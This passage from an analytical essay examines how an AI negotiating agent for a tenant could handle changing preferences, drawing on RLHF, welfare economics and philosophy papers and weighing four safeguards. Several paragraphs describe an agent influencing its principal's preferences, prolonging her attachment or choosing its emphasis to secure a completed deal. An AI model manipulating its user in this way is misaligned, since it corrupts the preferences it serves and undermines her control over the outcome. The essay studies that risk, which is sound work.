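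Some influence aims only at getting clearer answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to influence people so that the preferences they express fit the model a program uses to learn from them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Carroll and colleagues compare with final scoring.) The paper assumes a true reward function that the program tries to approximate. If the tenant had such a function, it would be useful to help her answer in a form the program can learn from. But if the help also changed what she wanted, a closer fit between her answers and the model would no longer show that the program had learned her preferences more accurately.

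### Change and noise in the same person

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how often people reverse trade-offs when nobody is trying to influence them. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, responses to the same comparison changed about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. Answers changed least when nearly every feature favoured one patient. Choosing between leases that differ in several terms is more like the harder comparisons.

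Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as time went on, while others varied in no clear direction. Keswani and colleagues say that whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some mixture or neither depends on why the preference changed. They want the system to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness. That is sensible, but the cause can be hard to judge even in their own data. A person who ends up considering only life expectancy may have decided that nothing else matters, or may have got bored. The tenant's attachment is neither reflection nor tiredness, so her agent wouldn't know which preference to follow even if it could tell the two apart perfectly.

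### Limits on how far an agent may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, ask how an agent may affect the development of a person's preferences, rather than which preferences it should satisfy. They think an agent will inevitably influence the people who use it, and criticise ParetoUD because it would probably recommend doing nothing in many real cases. Their agent tries to increase a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper commitments, and avoid outcomes she would reject in hindsight. It should not change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual errors worse. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

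The factual constraint is the easiest to apply to a lease. If repeated offers had misled the tenant into believing that such flats normally have an elevator, an agent could correct her without judging how much she should like elevators.

The limit on influence is harder to apply. At each time t it requires

$$d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le\delta_{\max}$$

where d measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the agent's plan π and under a baseline plan π₀, and δ_max is the largest shift allowed. A second limit applies to the total over time. The baseline need not be inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, so one could compare the tenant's agent with a competent human letting adviser. That would avoid counting all protection from the landlord as interference. But the formula compares averages. A style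 of reporting that had an even chance of raising her value for an elevator from €40 to €80 or lowering it to zero would leave the average at €40 and pass.

The test of looking back has the same weakness as final scoring, since it relies on the judgment of a principal whose preferences the agent has helped to shape. The limit on influence is meant to contain this problem, but its success depends largely on how strict it is. Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, the distance measure and the baseline open, and acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgments. Their paper contains no experiment, so it is better evidence of what a designer would have to decide than of what would work.

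### What economists and philosophers would have the agent respect

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a standard that relies on choices alone. It counts option A as better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. When her choices conflict, they accept that the comparison is ambiguous and don't try to work out which choice reveals her true goals.

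At a rent of €r, the landlord's flat with a balcony scores 530 − r for the tenant. The flat elsewhere scores 25 on Monday and 65 on Friday. She would therefore choose the landlord's flat on both days if the rent is below €465, and on neither if it is above €505. Her choices conflict only between those rents. If the rent is €480, her agent could try to get another €16 off, and then would not have to decide which day's preferences to serve.

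Bernheim and Rangel also have to separate features of an option from circumstances of the choice, such as an arbitrary number someone has just seen. They suggest asking whether the feature would stay the same if someone else made the decision, as a car's color would. They treat hunger as relevant to welfare because it affects how a person experiences what she gets. The tenant's attachment to an elevator resembles hunger if she would miss having one every day for a year, but it resembles the arbitrary number if it affects her only while she is choosing. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to disregard choices made under confusion or manipulation, but an analyst would need grounds for calling a week of ordinary offers manipulation.

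Some behavioural economists would go further and correct the tenant's answer, because they think €40 is her true valuation and the rest is a psychological error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes there is a perfectly rational person trapped inside the real one. The gap between owners' and choosers' prices for a mug looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake. In another of their examples, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy ones. That pattern would be hard to defend, but it doesn't show whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the rational choice.

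Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. An agent could therefore stop the tenant from paying €20 extra for an identical lease, but it would have no similar authority to tell her that an elevator is really worth only €40. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends the idea behind such corrections without assuming an inner person. He appeals to structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together. This answers the psychological objection. But the tenant's attitudes could fit together at either €40 or €80, so coherence requires her to settle on a price without determining which one.

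In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden had already proposed judging an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people, without assuming that their preferences are coherent. By this standard, an agent does well by getting the tenant more leases to choose from and keeping them available for longer, whichever she takes. This removes the agent's reason to make her easier to please. However, she hired an agent partly to avoid sorting through leases herself, and when the landlord wants an answer by six o'clock, the standard does not determine which answer the agent should give.

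The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), would count the valuations of a person's past, present and future selves, each with a weight. If the €80 valuation gets weight w and the €40 valuation gets the rest, the flat elsewhere scores

$$25(1-w)+65w=25+40w$$

and beats the landlord's offer only if w exceeds 0.625. If the weight is the share of the year for which she holds each valuation, this is the same calculation as real-time scoring, with the same incentive to prolong the attachment. Fixed weights avoid that incentive, but someone has to set them, and Monday's tenant and Friday's tenant may set them differently.

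### Four rules for a negotiating agent

The tenant could set limits before the talks begin. This gives her first preferences the most authority, but she doesn't have to state an exact price. If she tells the agent on Monday that an elevator is worth between €40 and €80 to her, the agent can refuse the balcony flat above €505, accept it below €465, and consult her in between.

Limits are less useful if the principal can lift them when tempted. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asks it to help her order fast food. If it obeys the new request, the earlier instruction had little effect, and if it refuses, her past self is controlling her present one. Delaying changes by a day or two would be a reasonable compromise when negotiating a lease, but that is too long for a decision about dinner.

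Asking her to confirm the deal at the end means that her Friday preferences decide the outcome. This protects her if the agent misunderstood her on Monday, and it respects her right to change her mind. It doesn't protect her from attachment, because she will be asked when the attachment is probably strongest. It also gives an agent rewarded for completed deals a reason to influence her answer beforehand.

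A cooling-off period gives her later preferences more authority, but the usual kind, a right to cancel after signing, would not prevent her regret. She could cancel the lease on the other flat, but by then the landlord may have let his to someone else. She needs him to hold his offer open while she thinks. Suppose there is an even chance that her attachment will fade within a week. If it does, taking his flat instead of the other one gains her 25 points a month, or €300 over a year, so the delay would be worth up to €150 to her. The agent could offer him part of that to wait.

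Neutral reporting of offers seems the least controversial of the four, but the agent has to report them in some form. Infante and colleagues discuss Thaler and Cass Sunstein's similar problem of a cafeteria where customers tend to take the most prominent food. The director cannot avoid influencing them, because she has to put the food somewhere. Likewise, an agent that sends a separate message about each of five offers with an elevator may create more attachment than one that reports all five in a single table, though Gimpel's experiment didn't compare the two.

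A fixed format would at least stop the agent from choosing its emphasis to get a particular answer. Kanwal and Tran distinguish an agent's actions from how it presents information, which they treat as something designers and institutions control. For the tenant, a designer could require the agent to list every distinct offer once, with the same terms in the same order, and to give the landlord's exact words on request. The format would still influence her a little, but the agent could not adjust that influence to improve its own score.

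### Whether first preferences get in the way of learning

One objection to distrusting later preferences is that people often learn what they want by looking at what is available, and an agent that holds them to their first answers will keep them from benefiting from what they learn. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems tied closely to users' past preferences become less suited to a changing environment. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. By serving those preferences, it may encourage habits he would otherwise have come to question.

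The objection is strong when the tenant has learned a fact, such as which floor the flat is on, because she would have agreed on Monday that the fact should change her valuation. It is also fairly strong when she has learned about herself, perhaps by climbing a lot of stairs to look at flats, because her first figure was a guess and she now has a better one.

It is harder to say whether being offered an elevator five times could teach her anything of this kind. The offers may have led her to imagine, for the first time, coming home with heavy shopping, and that would be a kind of learning. Or she may simply have got used to the idea of having an elevator. Asking her why she wants one won't reliably show which happened, since someone who has grown attached to the idea without noticing can still mention the shopping.

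A rule that only the tenant can change her agent's figure for the elevator allows for both possibilities. She could change it at any time, preferably after seeing the offers side by side and when nobody was waiting for her answer. This would slow her down, and a landlord with other applicants may not wait.
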